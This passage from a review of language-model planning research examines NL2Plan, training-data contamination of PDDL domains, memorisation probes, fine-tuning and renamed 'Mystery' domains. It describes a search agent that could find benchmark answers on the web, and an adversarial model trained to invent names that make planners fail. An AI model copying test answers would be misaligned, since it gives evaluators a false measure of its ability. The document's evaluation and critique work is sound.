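In the four-vertex graph, a one-way line can let the planner put two neighbours in the set together. If the file lists b as a neighbour of a, but not a as a neighbour of b, a rule that looks up b's neighbours won't find a. The reviewer's checklist included a question about whether any predicate should work in both directions, but the mistake went uncorrected on both tasks.

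In the two Household failures, NL2Plan reported that it had found no plan. In the other three failures, it returned an invalid plan. Gestrin and colleagues note that with correct problem files, these three would also have ended in "No plan found", because of the mistakes in the domains. That would still be a failure, but a less dangerous one than giving a real robot an invalid plan to carry out.

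### Familiar and unfamiliar domains compared

Gestrin and colleagues conclude that their precautions make the experiment "representative for applying NL2Plan to new, unseen domains and tasks". This is a stronger claim than saying that NL2Plan beats step-by-step prompting, and there is little evidence for it.

NL2Plan solved 6 of 9 tasks on the three domains that GPT-4 may have seen in some form, and 1 of 3 on plain ISR. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a gap at least this large in the same direction would be about 0.36 if familiarity made no difference. Even if NL2Plan had failed all three ISR tasks, the probability would have been 0.09. Three tasks on one new domain could hardly have revealed an effect of memory, so the results don't rule one out.

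The answer also depends on whether Household counts as an old or a new domain. Grouping it with ISR as new, as the dates suggest, gives 5 of 6 on the old domains and 2 of 6 on the new ones, and the probability falls to 0.12. The better result on the old domains fits a benefit from memory, but the probability is still unremarkable.

All these calculations overstate the evidence, because the tasks within a domain are not independent. To save money, Gestrin and colleagues ran the complete system only on the easy task of each domain. For the medium and hard tasks, they reused the domain generated for the easy one and had GPT-4 write only a new problem file. A single mistake in the ISR domain therefore made both harder tasks unsolvable. In effect, the study examined five generated domains, two of them for versions of the same puzzle. Another run might have produced different results, since early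 tests on Logistics generated different domains from the same input even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

If only the complete runs are counted, there is no gap, because NL2Plan solved the easy task in all five cases, including plain ISR. This is mildly encouraging for its use on new domains, but easy tasks are unlikely to reveal a difference.

GPT-4 saw the easy task when it wrote the domain, and it left out things needed only for the harder tasks that reused the domain. The easy household task, for example, was to switch on a lamp and switch off a humidifier, which doesn't require a rule for heating pizza. In Tyreworld and Household, Gestrin and colleagues therefore added the missing types, predicates and actions by hand, without changing what GPT-4 had written. Four of the nine tasks in the familiar domains used these additions, and NL2Plan solved only one of the four. Without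 them, NL2Plan solved 5 of 5 tasks in the familiar domains and 1 of 3 in ISR. This widens the gap, but three of those five tasks are easy ones.

A difference in score between ISR and the other three domains would be hard to interpret in any case. Blocksworld, Tyreworld and Household are about physical objects, so a model can draw on ordinary knowledge of tables, cars and kitchens, whereas ISR is pure graph theory. A model could do worse on ISR because common sense helps less, even if it had never seen a PDDL file for any of the four domains.

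The PDDL for ISR was just as unfamiliar in both versions, yet the two sentences added in the assisted version raised the score from 1 to 3. They probably helped by making the obvious rule work without an exception. If "remove" comes first, the old vertex has already left the set when the planner checks whether the new one may enter. This suggests that GPT-4 failed on plain ISR because it chose an awkward way to model the puzzle, and that it could write a working domain for an unfamiliar world once it had a better way to model it.

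But a memorised domain file would also provide a good choice of actions. In assisted ISR, the researchers described the structure of the reference domain in English. In Blocksworld or Tyreworld, GPT-4 could have got the same kind of help from its training data. The improvement therefore doesn't rule out that memory helped on the older domains. The extra sentences make these three tasks a different test, so a fairer overall score excludes them. NL2Plan then scores 7 of 12 and step-by-step prompting scores 2 of 12.

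The Blocksworld domain that NL2Plan produced is more direct evidence, and it doesn't look like a copy of the standard file. GPT-4 wrote two predicates, "on" and "holding", instead of the usual five. It used a single "pick_block" action for lifting a block off the table or off another block, and treated the table as one more place where a block can be. It represented an empty hand as the robot holding no block. NL2Plan's procedure of defining types first probably pushed GPT-4 towards a different design, and GPT-4 may still have benefited from having read about Blocksworld.

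### The October 2025 revision

After the workshop paper, Gestrin and colleagues planned a larger conference evaluation with six domains and Llama-3 70B, a model with downloadable weights. In October 2025 they posted a revised paper with seven domains. Five are new and therefore, they say, absent from the model's training data. In 2024, ISR was the only domain they added for this reason.

They also changed the comparison. In the revision, the competing method has a language model write the PDDL files directly and a validator check them, and the abstract reports that NL2Plan does better. This is a fairer test of the six-step procedure. In 2024, a memorised domain file could have helped NL2Plan much more than its competitor, which wrote only plans. Both methods now write PDDL, so both can use a memorised file where one exists, and there is none for a new domain.

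Using five new domains instead of one also addresses the weakest part of the original design, in which a single unlucky modelling choice could determine most of the result for unfamiliar worlds. The new domains still aren't matched to the old ones in difficulty, so a lower score on them wouldn't measure how much memory contributes. A new domain can also closely resemble an old one. For instance, a model that has learned Logistics has an advantage in a domain where a robot carries samples between laboratories, even if nobody has published that domain's file.

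Once a new domain is published, it remains new only to models trained earlier. In March 2025 the project's public code still contained just the 2024 domains. Later studies have made greater use of new domains. *ALPSBench*, a 2026 benchmark, has 24 new domains, all written by hand.

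## Signs that older competition domains are in the training data

Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for Blocksworld. They can compare a domain's release date with a model's training cut-off (the date at which its training data ends). Barman, the newest of the established domains described above, dates from the 2011 competition, years before the first large language model, so any model's training data could include these domains. Household, however, can't be in the training data of a model whose cut-off is before May 2023.

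A training cut-off date can show that a model has not seen a domain, but it cannot confirm that the model has, because companies filter web text, remove duplicates and may drop unusual file types. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) makes the usual argument that Blocksworld has existed for decades and the leading models train on most publicly available data. This makes exposure likely but does not prove that a model was trained on any particular file.

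There is little public PDDL, so the same famous domains probably appear online again and again, and models memorise best what appears often in their training data. For *TEXT2WORLD*, a benchmark for domain generation, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,801 PDDL files from public repositories and planning competitions. Only 264 remained after they discarded files that didn't parse, near-duplicates, very large domains and unsuitable ones. They also report that few domains are available online.

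Research papers on language models also publish material from these domains. *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning* (Li, Chen and Varakantham, 2024) prints the rules of Blocksworld in English, its predicates, and an example problem with its solution. The Text2World paper prints the full Grid domain from the 1998 competition next to two English descriptions of it. A model trained on that paper has both a domain-generation question and its answer in its training data.

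### Searching the training data directly

Some training datasets are public, so researchers can search them for test material. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) searched The Pile, a large text collection, and The Stack, a collection of source code, for solutions to two sets of Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. It found that a significant portion had leaked. Models did much better on exercises whose solutions resembled something in their training data, regardless of difficulty or length.

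Those were Python exercises, so the result shows only that public code datasets contain benchmark answers. The same search would be easy for planning domains, because hardly anyone outside planning writes terms like "handempty" or "jack-down". Finding the Tyreworld file in The Stack would establish the first level of contamination for every model trained on the full dataset, but it would not show how well those models remember the file.

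### Asking GPT-4 to complete a domain file

Researchers can instead test what a closed model has memorized. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of a domain file, which cover little more than the domain's name and some standard opening lines, and had it write the rest. They then searched its output and the real file for matching sequences of ten tokens, allowing up to four differences, a rule taken from the contamination analysis for the 2023 language model Llama 2. They ignored PDDL keywords and variables, which appear in every domain.

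Domains from two earlier studies, including one by Guan and colleagues, had an average contamination rate of 0.47, compared with 0.04 for the Text2World domains.

A short example shows what such a rate measures. The paper describes the calculation in a single sentence, so the example makes two assumptions: each name counts as one token, and the rate is the share of ten-name sequences that match. Without keywords and variables, the Blocksworld actions for picking up a block and putting it down reduce to 14 names:

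```
pick-up   clear  ontable  handempty  holding  clear  ontable  handempty
put-down  holding  clear  ontable  handempty  holding
```

These contain five overlapping sequences of ten names, one starting at each of the first five names. Suppose the model reproduces both actions except that it renames some predicates.

| Predicates the model renames | Differences in each of the five sequences | Sequences that match | Rate |
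|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| "ontable" | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| "ontable" and "handempty" | 4, 4, 5, 5, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| "ontable", "handempty" and "holding" | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

All four versions have the same logic, so a planner would find the same plans with any of them. The measure detects memorized wording, so a model that has memorized how Blocksworld works but uses other names scores zero.

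The rate can also overstate contamination, because a model could guess natural names like "holding" and "clear" without having read the file. The Text2World domains serve as a rough control. GPT-4 could guess names there too but matched only 4% of the time, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain the rate of 0.47. It may explain part of it, though, because a domain like Logistics reuses very few predicates, and a model that guesses them correctly will match many sequences.

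Comparing the old and new domains in Guan and colleagues' set would have been most useful. Tyreworld and Logistics are old, and Household was new in 2023, so a high rate on the two old domains and a low rate on Household would be strong evidence of memorization. The published averages don't separate the results by domain.

### What a low rate means

Hu and colleagues conclude that performance on their benchmark reflects understanding of the domains rather than memorisation. But their files came from public repositories and competitions, as did the files that scored 0.47. Grid has been public since 1998, as long as the competition version of Logistics. The low rate shows that GPT-4 could not recite these files from their opening lines, but they may still have been in its training data. The paper says that removing contamination completely is hard because PDDL is so widespread.

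A model that has seen a file once among billions of documents and can't reproduce any of it probably gains little from having seen it. The benchmark scores are consistent with weak recall. The prompts listed every predicate and action but left out the preconditions and effects. DeepSeek-R1, the best of 16 models, scored below 60% on both at its first attempt, and a model that had memorized the files would have done better.

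The probe may understate how much GPT-4 has memorized, however. The prompt was only the first twenty tokens of the file, and a full English description of the domain might draw out memorized material that those tokens don't. The probe also tested only GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the published rates don't show how much current models have memorized. Anyone with access to a current model could repeat the test in an afternoon.

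### What exposure to solved problems buys

Researchers can also create the exposure themselves by continuing a model's training on solved planning problems, which is called **fine-tuning**. They then test the model on problems that are like and unlike those it trained on. They know exactly what the model saw during this extra training.

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of 600 other problems, compared with 6 for the original model, and they took this as a sign that fine-tuning doesn't help much. Later models gained far more. Li, Chen and Varakantham fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which originally solved 3.6% of problems with four blocks. It solved 62% after 100 training examples and 92% after 1,000.

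| Study | Model | Training problems | Score on similar problems | Score on different problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues | GPT-3 | 1,000 from Blocksworld | 20% | – |
| Li, Chen and Varakantham | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 with four blocks | 92% | 66% with five blocks, 34% with six |
| Li, Chen and Varakantham | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 from Blocksworld | 72% | 0.3% in Logistics |
| Li, Chen and Varakantham | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 400 from Logistics | 46% | 3% in Blocksworld |

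Two studies from 2026 are larger. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They made the problems with Seipp and colleagues' generators and the solutions with a classical planner. The model then solved almost all of 166 new problems of the same size. On PlanBench problems with more blocks, it solved 59% with six, 31% with seven, 14% with eight, and 6% with nine or ten. These percentages are averages of three training runs whose results differed widely, especially at six blocks.

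The near-perfect score on "new" problems is less impressive than it looks. Three, four or five blocks can rest in 13, 73 or 501 arrangements, for a total of 587. Including the states in which the hand holds a block brings the total to 1,013, exactly the number of different goal states in one of the full training sets that Emami and colleagues built from random moves. A test problem with three to five blocks can therefore combine a start and a goal in a new way, but every state it can involve is already in that set. Almost every state of a ten-block problem, by contrast, is new.

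The model trained on random moves never reached the goal in problems with six or more blocks, yet between half and three quarters of its plans for them contained no illegal move. It had learned the rules well enough to apply them to larger problems, but it had been trained only on random sequences of a few moves and had no method for reaching a goal many moves away.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 40,000 solved problems from ten competition domains, including Blocksworld. It solved 83% of new problems from those domains and none of 500 problems from two others, Rover and Briefcase. The prompt contained the complete PDDL rules of the unfamiliar domains, so the model had all the information a classical planner would need.

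Belcamino and colleagues then tried rewarding the model whenever VAL accepted its plan, instead of training it to imitate a planner's answer. The model reached its best level in half the training time but still solved nothing in the two new domains. Removing the time stamps and brackets from the training plans, without changing the actions, significantly lowered the score on familiar domains.

Exposure to solved problems therefore helps a lot on problems of the same size in the same domain, less on larger problems, and almost not at all in another domain. A high Blocksworld score alone can't distinguish a model that plans well from one that was trained on solved Blocksworld problems.

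The experiments probably exaggerate how narrow the benefit is in ordinary models. Fine-tuning ends a model's training with thousands of similar problems, which can make it lose other abilities. Li, Chen and Varakantham's models sometimes did worse in the second domain than they had before fine-tuning. Models trained on both domains together learned both and often did slightly better than models trained on one. Commercial models are trained on planning problems mixed with everything else, which is closer to training on both domains together. The models in all these studies are also old or small, and frontier models now solve large problems in several domains.

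### Rules without plans

Li, Chen and Varakantham checked why the models failed before fine-tuning. They found that the answer format was not the cause and concluded that the models had seen too few planning tasks in their original training. This conclusion seems to contradict the case for contamination.

The two views are compatible if the models had seen mostly rules and few plans. A repository with the Blocksworld domain file may contain hundreds of problem files and no solutions, because anyone who wants a solution can run a planner. A model trained on such repositories has the first and second levels of contamination described earlier but little of the third, which helps with domain generation but hardly at all with direct planning. GPT-4 fits this pattern, since it was good at recalling or guessing the text of older domains but solved only about a third of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems.

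The third level is also easy to add. Emami and colleagues needed only a public generator and a public planner to produce tens of thousands of solved problems. A company could do the same for a commercial model, and its users would see only the higher score. Training on planning problems is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it changes what a Blocksworld test measures.

### Exposure to other domain files

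All of these experiments test direct planning. Text2World provides some evidence about domain generation. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 601 artificial domains with descriptions. The eight-billion-parameter model never produced a domain that parsed before fine-tuning, but afterwards 53% of its domains parsed on the first attempt.

Adding two well-known domains, Gripper and Blocksworld, to the prompt as worked examples raised the share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's domains that parsed from 46% to 78%, and its score for preconditions from 37% to 66%. Nearly all of the gain in the precondition score came from the increase in parsing, because a domain that doesn't parse scores zero. Among the domains that did parse, the average precondition score was about 82% without the examples and 84% with them. The examples helped the model write PDDL that parses but barely improved its choice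 of preconditions.

GPT-4o-mini got slightly worse at producing valid files with the same two examples, so even the help with syntax depends on the model.

General exposure to PDDL therefore looks like a minor problem for a fair test. It makes a model's files more likely to parse in both old and new domains. It is more serious if a model has already read the exact file it must write, and none of these experiments recreates that situation. One could test this directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the Tyreworld file and another on an unrelated file of similar length, then giving both the same English description of Tyreworld.

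### Reworded copies

Companies that try to keep benchmarks out of their training data mostly search for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for **semantic duplicates**, which such searches miss. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test item but has the same underlying solution, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They call training on such items **soft contamination**.

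They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all of its training data. They converted 260 gigabytes of that data into numerical representations of meaning, picked out the passages closest to each test item, and used another language model to judge which were real duplicates. Every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

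The search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since corrected this. A company's general assurance that it has cleaned its data is weak evidence, since even developers who publish everything and run the usual checks can miss about half a test set.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those items and on the other half, which the model had not seen copies of. Texts on similar subjects that weren't duplicates had almost no effect. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, scores on the unseen half rose by 10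 to 11 points.

They call this shallow generalisation, because the benefit extends to new items from the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The evidence that it mostly doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weaker, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the one they used for MuSR, which made any improvement hard to detect. They also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the experiment shows the effect duplicates can have but doesn't show that they affected Olmo's published score. The size of the effect also varied between benchmarks.

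The study covers programming and logic, not planning, but Blocksworld fits the description unusually well. Every Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and rebuilding the stacks. By the study's definition, a textbook page that explains this method is nearly a duplicate of every Blocksworld problem, including those not yet generated.

Shallow generalisation also undermines a common precaution in fine-tuning studies, which is to remove the test problems from the training set. In the MuSR experiment, the model improved as much on items it had never seen as on the others. The same probably happens in Blocksworld, where the fine-tuned models did very well on new problems of a familiar size.

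### Agents that search the web

A model that can search the web doesn't need to have memorised a domain, because it can look the domain up during the test. *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates domains this way. One agent searches the web for details missing from the description, a second writes the domain, and two more test it and send back errors. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, the system averaged 75% on Text2World's scores for predicates, parameters, preconditions and effects, compared with 39% when the model wrote the domain in one attempt.

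The original files for Text2World are on the public web, so the search agent could in principle find the answer and pass it on. As one of two precautions, Hu and colleagues blocked some websites. Their examples are the benchmark's own page on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets, and the code repositories behind two other benchmarks. The examples don't include the planning repositories that files like Grid come from.

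They also checked the agent's retrieval logs afterwards. For each of the 101 test domains, they split the reference file and everything the agent had retrieved into tokens at the spaces, and found no ten tokens in a row that appeared in both.

This is good evidence that the agent didn't retrieve exact copies, but the rule is much stricter than the one in Text2World. These are ten tokens from the Blocksworld pick-up action:

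```
(:action pick-up :parameters (?x) :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x)
```

If a web page has the same action with `?ob` in place of `?x`, three of the ten tokens differ and the sequence no longer matches. Variables appear every few tokens in a PDDL action, so renaming that one variable throughout would hide a complete copy of the file. Different spacing could do the same. The Text2World rule would detect copies with either change because it ignores variables and allows four differences. Since the logs still exist, running that rule on them would be a simple improvement.

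It is also unclear how much the searching helped. Hu and colleagues removed the search agent only in a test on simulated physical environments, where the system's score for controlling them fell from 0.48 to 0.29. On Text2World, the gain could come largely from the testing agents. A single agent that could search the web and run a validator, but had no separate testers, already averaged 70%.

Looking up a known domain is sensible in a working system, but in a test of whether a model can write a domain from a description, it lets the model copy the answer. Using domains newer than the model's training cut-off does not prevent this. They stay out of training data until the next model is trained, but a search agent can find them on the day they are published.

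## Experiments that rename the domain or draw new problems

Researchers can keep using an old domain but make it harder for models to answer from memory. They can generate unpublished problems or rename everything in existing ones, which is called obfuscation, and some studies do both. A short program can do either, so researchers have tested many models this way.

### The three-block problem under other names

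The table shows the six-step plan for the three-block problem in three vocabularies. The misleading words come from Mystery Blocksworld, PlanBench's renamed version of Blocksworld, and the random strings come from a 2024 study by the same research group.

| Step | Usual names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A | wio5amhq7814n006 C A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C | kip9uw781pv62umn C |
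| 3 | pick up B | attack B | u64y1a9apusmslxb B |
| 4 | stack B on C | overcome B from C | j4gv801gnu2it0yj B C |
| 5 | pick up A | attack A | u64y1a9apusmslxb A |
| 6 | stack A on B | overcome A from B | j4gv801gnu2it0yj A B |

The facts also have new names. In the misleading version, a clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", and a block in the hand is in "pain". A block "craves" the block underneath it, and an empty hand is "harmony". At the start, C craves A, A and B are planets, B and C are provinces, and there is harmony. The goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C.

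The prompt still gives all the rules. To attack an object, for example, there must be harmony and the object must be both a province and a planet. Afterwards, the object is in pain and those three conditions are false. This is the pick-up action under new names, so a careful reader could solve the problem without suspecting that it was about blocks.

The two kinds of renaming cause different difficulties. Misleading words have the wrong associations for the task. Even the "from" in "overcome B from C" is misleading, because the action puts B onto C. Random strings avoid this problem, but the model has to reproduce sixteen meaningless characters every time it names an action.

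Testing planners on disguised domains is older than language models. Valmeekam and colleagues mention that Drew McDermott put such domains into the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners were domain-independent. Classical planners pass this check automatically.

### GPT-4 on Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same problems under different names and with several kinds of prompt. The table shows how many it solved.

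| Prompt | Usual names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one example with every step explained | 214 | 54 | – |
| PDDL, one solved example | 75 | 17 | – |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | – |

Given one solved example in English, GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems with the usual names, 4% with misleading words and 2% with random strings. InstructGPT, an older model, solved 41 problems with the usual names and 14 (2.3%) with misleading words. GPT-3.5 solved none of the renamed problems in English and usually answered that the problems had no solution.

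The English prompts differ in format as well as names. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in sentences about hands and blocks, while the misleading one lists which facts must be true before and after each action. Part of the drop could come from that change. The PDDL prompts have the same format under both sets of names, and the score without an example still fell from 106 to 3.

In two further experiments, GPT-4 again did worse with misleading words than with the usual names. The researchers took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each version and sent it VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of the 50 with the usual names but only 5 with misleading words. They also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. With the usual names, starting from GPT-4's plans instead of an empty plan cut LPG's average search from 15.8 steps to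 8.9. With misleading words, the search took 16.1 steps, so GPT-4's plans didn't help.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes were "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning", since reasoning should still work when the names change. With misleading words, explaining every step in the example raised the score from 26 to 54, too large an increase to put down to chance, although they reported that the explanations made no significant difference. With the usual names, the score barely changed. Writing out the state after each action apparently helped most when the words gave no guidance, and the reasoning models that came a year later do this kind of work at length.

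The researchers also didn't test people on the misleading version, so nobody knows how far human scores would have fallen. Under the usual names, 39 of 50 people solved the one problem they each tried.

### The o1 models in 2024

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. The scores below are for prompts without a solved example. Llama 3.1 405B scored highest of the non-reasoning models on plain Blocksworld.

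| Model | Usual names | Misleading words | New random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |

No ordinary model reached 5% with misleading words, even when given an example, so o1-preview's 52.8% was a large improvement. But the misleading vocabulary had been public for about two years by then, so a model could have learned from the web that "harmony" means an empty hand. The researchers therefore made a new set of random strings that no model could have seen.

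The fall from 52.8% to 37.3% may not be evidence of such a leak, because the researchers changed the prompt format at the same time. Random strings are probably just harder to work with, since GPT-4 also did worse with them than with misleading words in 2023, when both vocabularies were new. In Logistics, o1-preview fell from 94% to 52% with new random strings.

Renaming also made o1-preview slower. On average, it took 40 seconds per problem with the usual names, 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings. Fast Downward, a classical planner, took 0.12 seconds in every case and solved every problem. In a separate run with random strings, o1-preview classified 11.5% of solvable problems as impossible, a mistake it never made with the usual names.

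o1-preview's accuracy fell even further on larger problems than on renamed ones. On 110 new problems with 6 to 20 blocks, all needing at least 20 steps, it solved only 24% under the usual names, compared with 97.8% on small problems. Memorised solutions may have contributed to the 97.8%, but longer plans also leave more room for mistakes, so this drop doesn't measure memorisation any better than the drop from renaming does.

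The researchers also gave GPT-4 a key that explained each misleading word in terms of blocks and a hand. Its score rose only to 10%, although it solved about 35% of the same problems under their usual names. Working out what the words meant can't have been GPT-4's only difficulty. It also had to translate the problem, plan, and translate the answer back, all in one response.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answers because a safety filter blocked its output as possibly dangerous, presumably in response to words like "attack" and "pain". Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, did get answers from the same model on Mystery Blocksworld, with solved examples in the prompt. The model solved 22.3% of the problems, and 37.8% when it repeatedly checked and revised its own plans. Replacing its checks with those of the plan validator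 VAL gave 37.3%, so better checking would not have helped. Under the usual names, checking and revising raised the score from 49.8% to 89.3%.

### New problems and random names in eight domains

In a study first published in 2025 and updated in 2026, Corrêa and colleagues combined new problems with new names. They used eight domains from the 2023 planning competition:

- Blocksworld
- Childsnack, in which an agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies
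- Floortile, in which robots paint a pattern on floor tiles
- Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers to their floors
- Rovers, in which planetary rovers collect samples and take pictures
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares
- Spanner, the shed domain described earlier
- Transport, in which vehicles deliver packages

For each domain they generated 45 new problems, so nobody could have stored the solutions in advance. The problems are in the same size ranges as the competition's and are far larger than PlanBench's. The biggest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and a classical planner found one Blocksworld plan with 1,194 steps.

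The models received the PDDL files, one solved example each from Gripper and Logistics, and a short checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, was the best of the three overall.

The researchers then replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings and ran the models again. The table shows how many of the 45 problems each system solved in each domain before and after the renaming, which did not change the planner's results.

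| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| **Domains Gemini recognised** | **105** | **104 → 97** | **73 → 43** | **50 → 12** |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
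| Miconic | 45 | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| **Domains Gemini did not recognise** | **129** | **141 → 134** | **132 → 109** | **107 → 81** |
| **Total of 360** | **234** | **245 → 231** | **205 → 152** | **157 → 93** |

Renaming reduced the number of problems solved by 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model from early 2025, solved 20 problems under the usual names and none after renaming. With every name scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro still came within three problems of the best planner, but its results differed greatly between domains. It easily beat Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, but solved only about half as many problems as Scorpion Maidu in Rovers.

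The table groups the domains by whether Gemini 3.1 Pro identified them in its reasoning text after every name had been replaced. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from the grid and the pushing of boxes. Corrêa and colleagues accept that earlier exposure may have helped it in the four domains it recognised.

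If recognising a domain had helped Gemini use much of what it had memorised, it should have lost a smaller share of problems in the four domains it recognised. It lost seven problems there (7%) and seven in the others (5%), so there is no sign of such an effect. However, these numbers are small and noisy. Gemini solved four more Transport problems after renaming and seven fewer Floortile problems. The comparison also can't show how much memory contributed overall, because in the recognised domains Gemini could use whatever it remembered both before and after renaming.

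The other four domains are more informative. The problems were new, the names were random, and nothing in Gemini's reasoning text suggested that it knew where the rules came from. It still solved 134 of 180 problems, compared with 129 for Scorpion Maidu and 142 for DecStar, another competition winner. Reasoning text may omit some of what influences an answer, so Gemini may have had some familiarity with the domains. But memorised solutions and familiar words can't explain this result, which is the study's best evidence that the model can plan.

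GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 show a different pattern from Gemini. In the four domains that Gemini recognised, GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76%, compared with 17% and 24% in the other four. Perhaps both models knew the first group by name but, unlike Gemini, failed to recognise it after renaming, and so couldn't use what they had memorised. Or perhaps planning without meaningful words is harder in those domains because mistakes are harder to undo. In Sokoban, for example, one wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck. Corrêa and colleagues report on recognition only for Gemini, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

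### What new problems and new names remove

New problems and new names test different parts of what a model may have learned. In the table, "method" means a general recipe, such as unstacking all the blocks first.

| What the model may have learned | New problems, usual names | Same problems, new names | New problems, new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to particular problems | no longer useful | harder to use | no longer useful |
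| The domain's rules and a method for solving it | fully usable | usable if the model recognises the structure | usable if the model recognises the structure |
| Ordinary knowledge of what the words mean | fully usable | removed | removed |

**New problems** prevent a model from repeating a stored solution if they are large enough. Three to five blocks allow so few arrangements that a "new" problem may closely resemble ones in the training data. Problems with hundreds of blocks avoid this, but the method of putting every block on the table works on them too. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably describe their new problems as reducing the risk of contamination.

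New names make it harder to connect the task with the training data, but the structure stays the same and can be distinctive. The random-string version of Blocksworld still has four actions, two that take one object and two that take a pair. One of the facts, the empty hand, involves no object. Anyone who knows the usual PDDL file well could recognise the domain from this pattern.

Renaming also removes the meaning of the original names, which a model can fairly use. A person who reads "pick up" expects to be holding something afterwards, and can check a plan against that expectation without looking up the rules. Without meaningful names, a model has to consult the written rules at every step, which takes more reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so some of its failures may have come from running out of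 tokens.

A drop in score after renaming is ambiguous. The new names may prevent the model from using memorized solutions or its knowledge of the original words, or they may simply add work. A high score after renaming is easier to interpret, because a model that plans well with random strings doesn't depend on the original names. Memory can then help only if the model recognizes the structure of the problem.

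*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) fine-tuned a model on planning problems and then tested it on Blocksworld with PlanBench's misleading words. The model solved none of the problems. It tended to ignore the new rules and write actions from the original Blocksworld. These errors are much clearer evidence of learned habit than a low score alone, although the fine-tuning probably strengthened the habit.

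### The choice of names

A model's score on a renamed domain also depends on which new names the researchers choose. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. They rewarded it whenever a target model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced an invalid plan, and also for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. A solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution.

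They then tested the names on DeepSeek-R1 and on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. In these Blocksworld results, the models received no feedback or solved example. Each score covers 250 problems, five per vocabulary.

| Names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Usual names | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
| Misleading names from the small model before training | 55% | 72% |
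| Misleading names from the small model after training | 33% | 40% |

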